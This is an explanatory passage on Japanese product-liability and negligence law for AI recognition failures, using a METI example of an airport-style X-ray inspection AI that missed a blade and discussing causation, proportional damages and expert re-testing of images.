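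Courts have sometimes presumed that a product was defective when someone used it normally and something abnormal happened. This rule is harder to apply to recognition systems. It is plainly abnormal for a robot to suddenly spin round for no reason, but if its AI fails to recognise a person carrying a stepladder, the failure may be within the limits the manufacturer described.

### Would a better AI have found the blade?

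Even if V proves that K used an AI that wasn't good enough, K can reply that a better one might have missed the same blade. In METI's example, K should have used an AI with 90% accuracy but used one with 70%. If these figures are detection rates, the weaker AI misses 30 of every 100 objects and the better one misses 10, so the better AI would have found at least 20 of the 30 objects the weaker one missed, or two-thirds.

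Japanese courts require a "high degree of probability" that the negligence caused the injury, and a two-thirds probability may not be enough on its own. In some lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, courts instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability that a plaintiff had the disease. Under that approach, V would receive ¥2 million for an injury assessed at ¥3 million. METI doubts that courts could use this method widely, but some members of the study group would not rule it out where statistics are the only evidence.

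An inspection case may have better evidence than statistics. If K kept the raw X-ray image of V's bag, an independent expert could run the better AI on it and see whether it flags the blade. The expert could also mix the image in with ordinary ones and show them to several inspectors. Without the image, V and K could argue only from averages.
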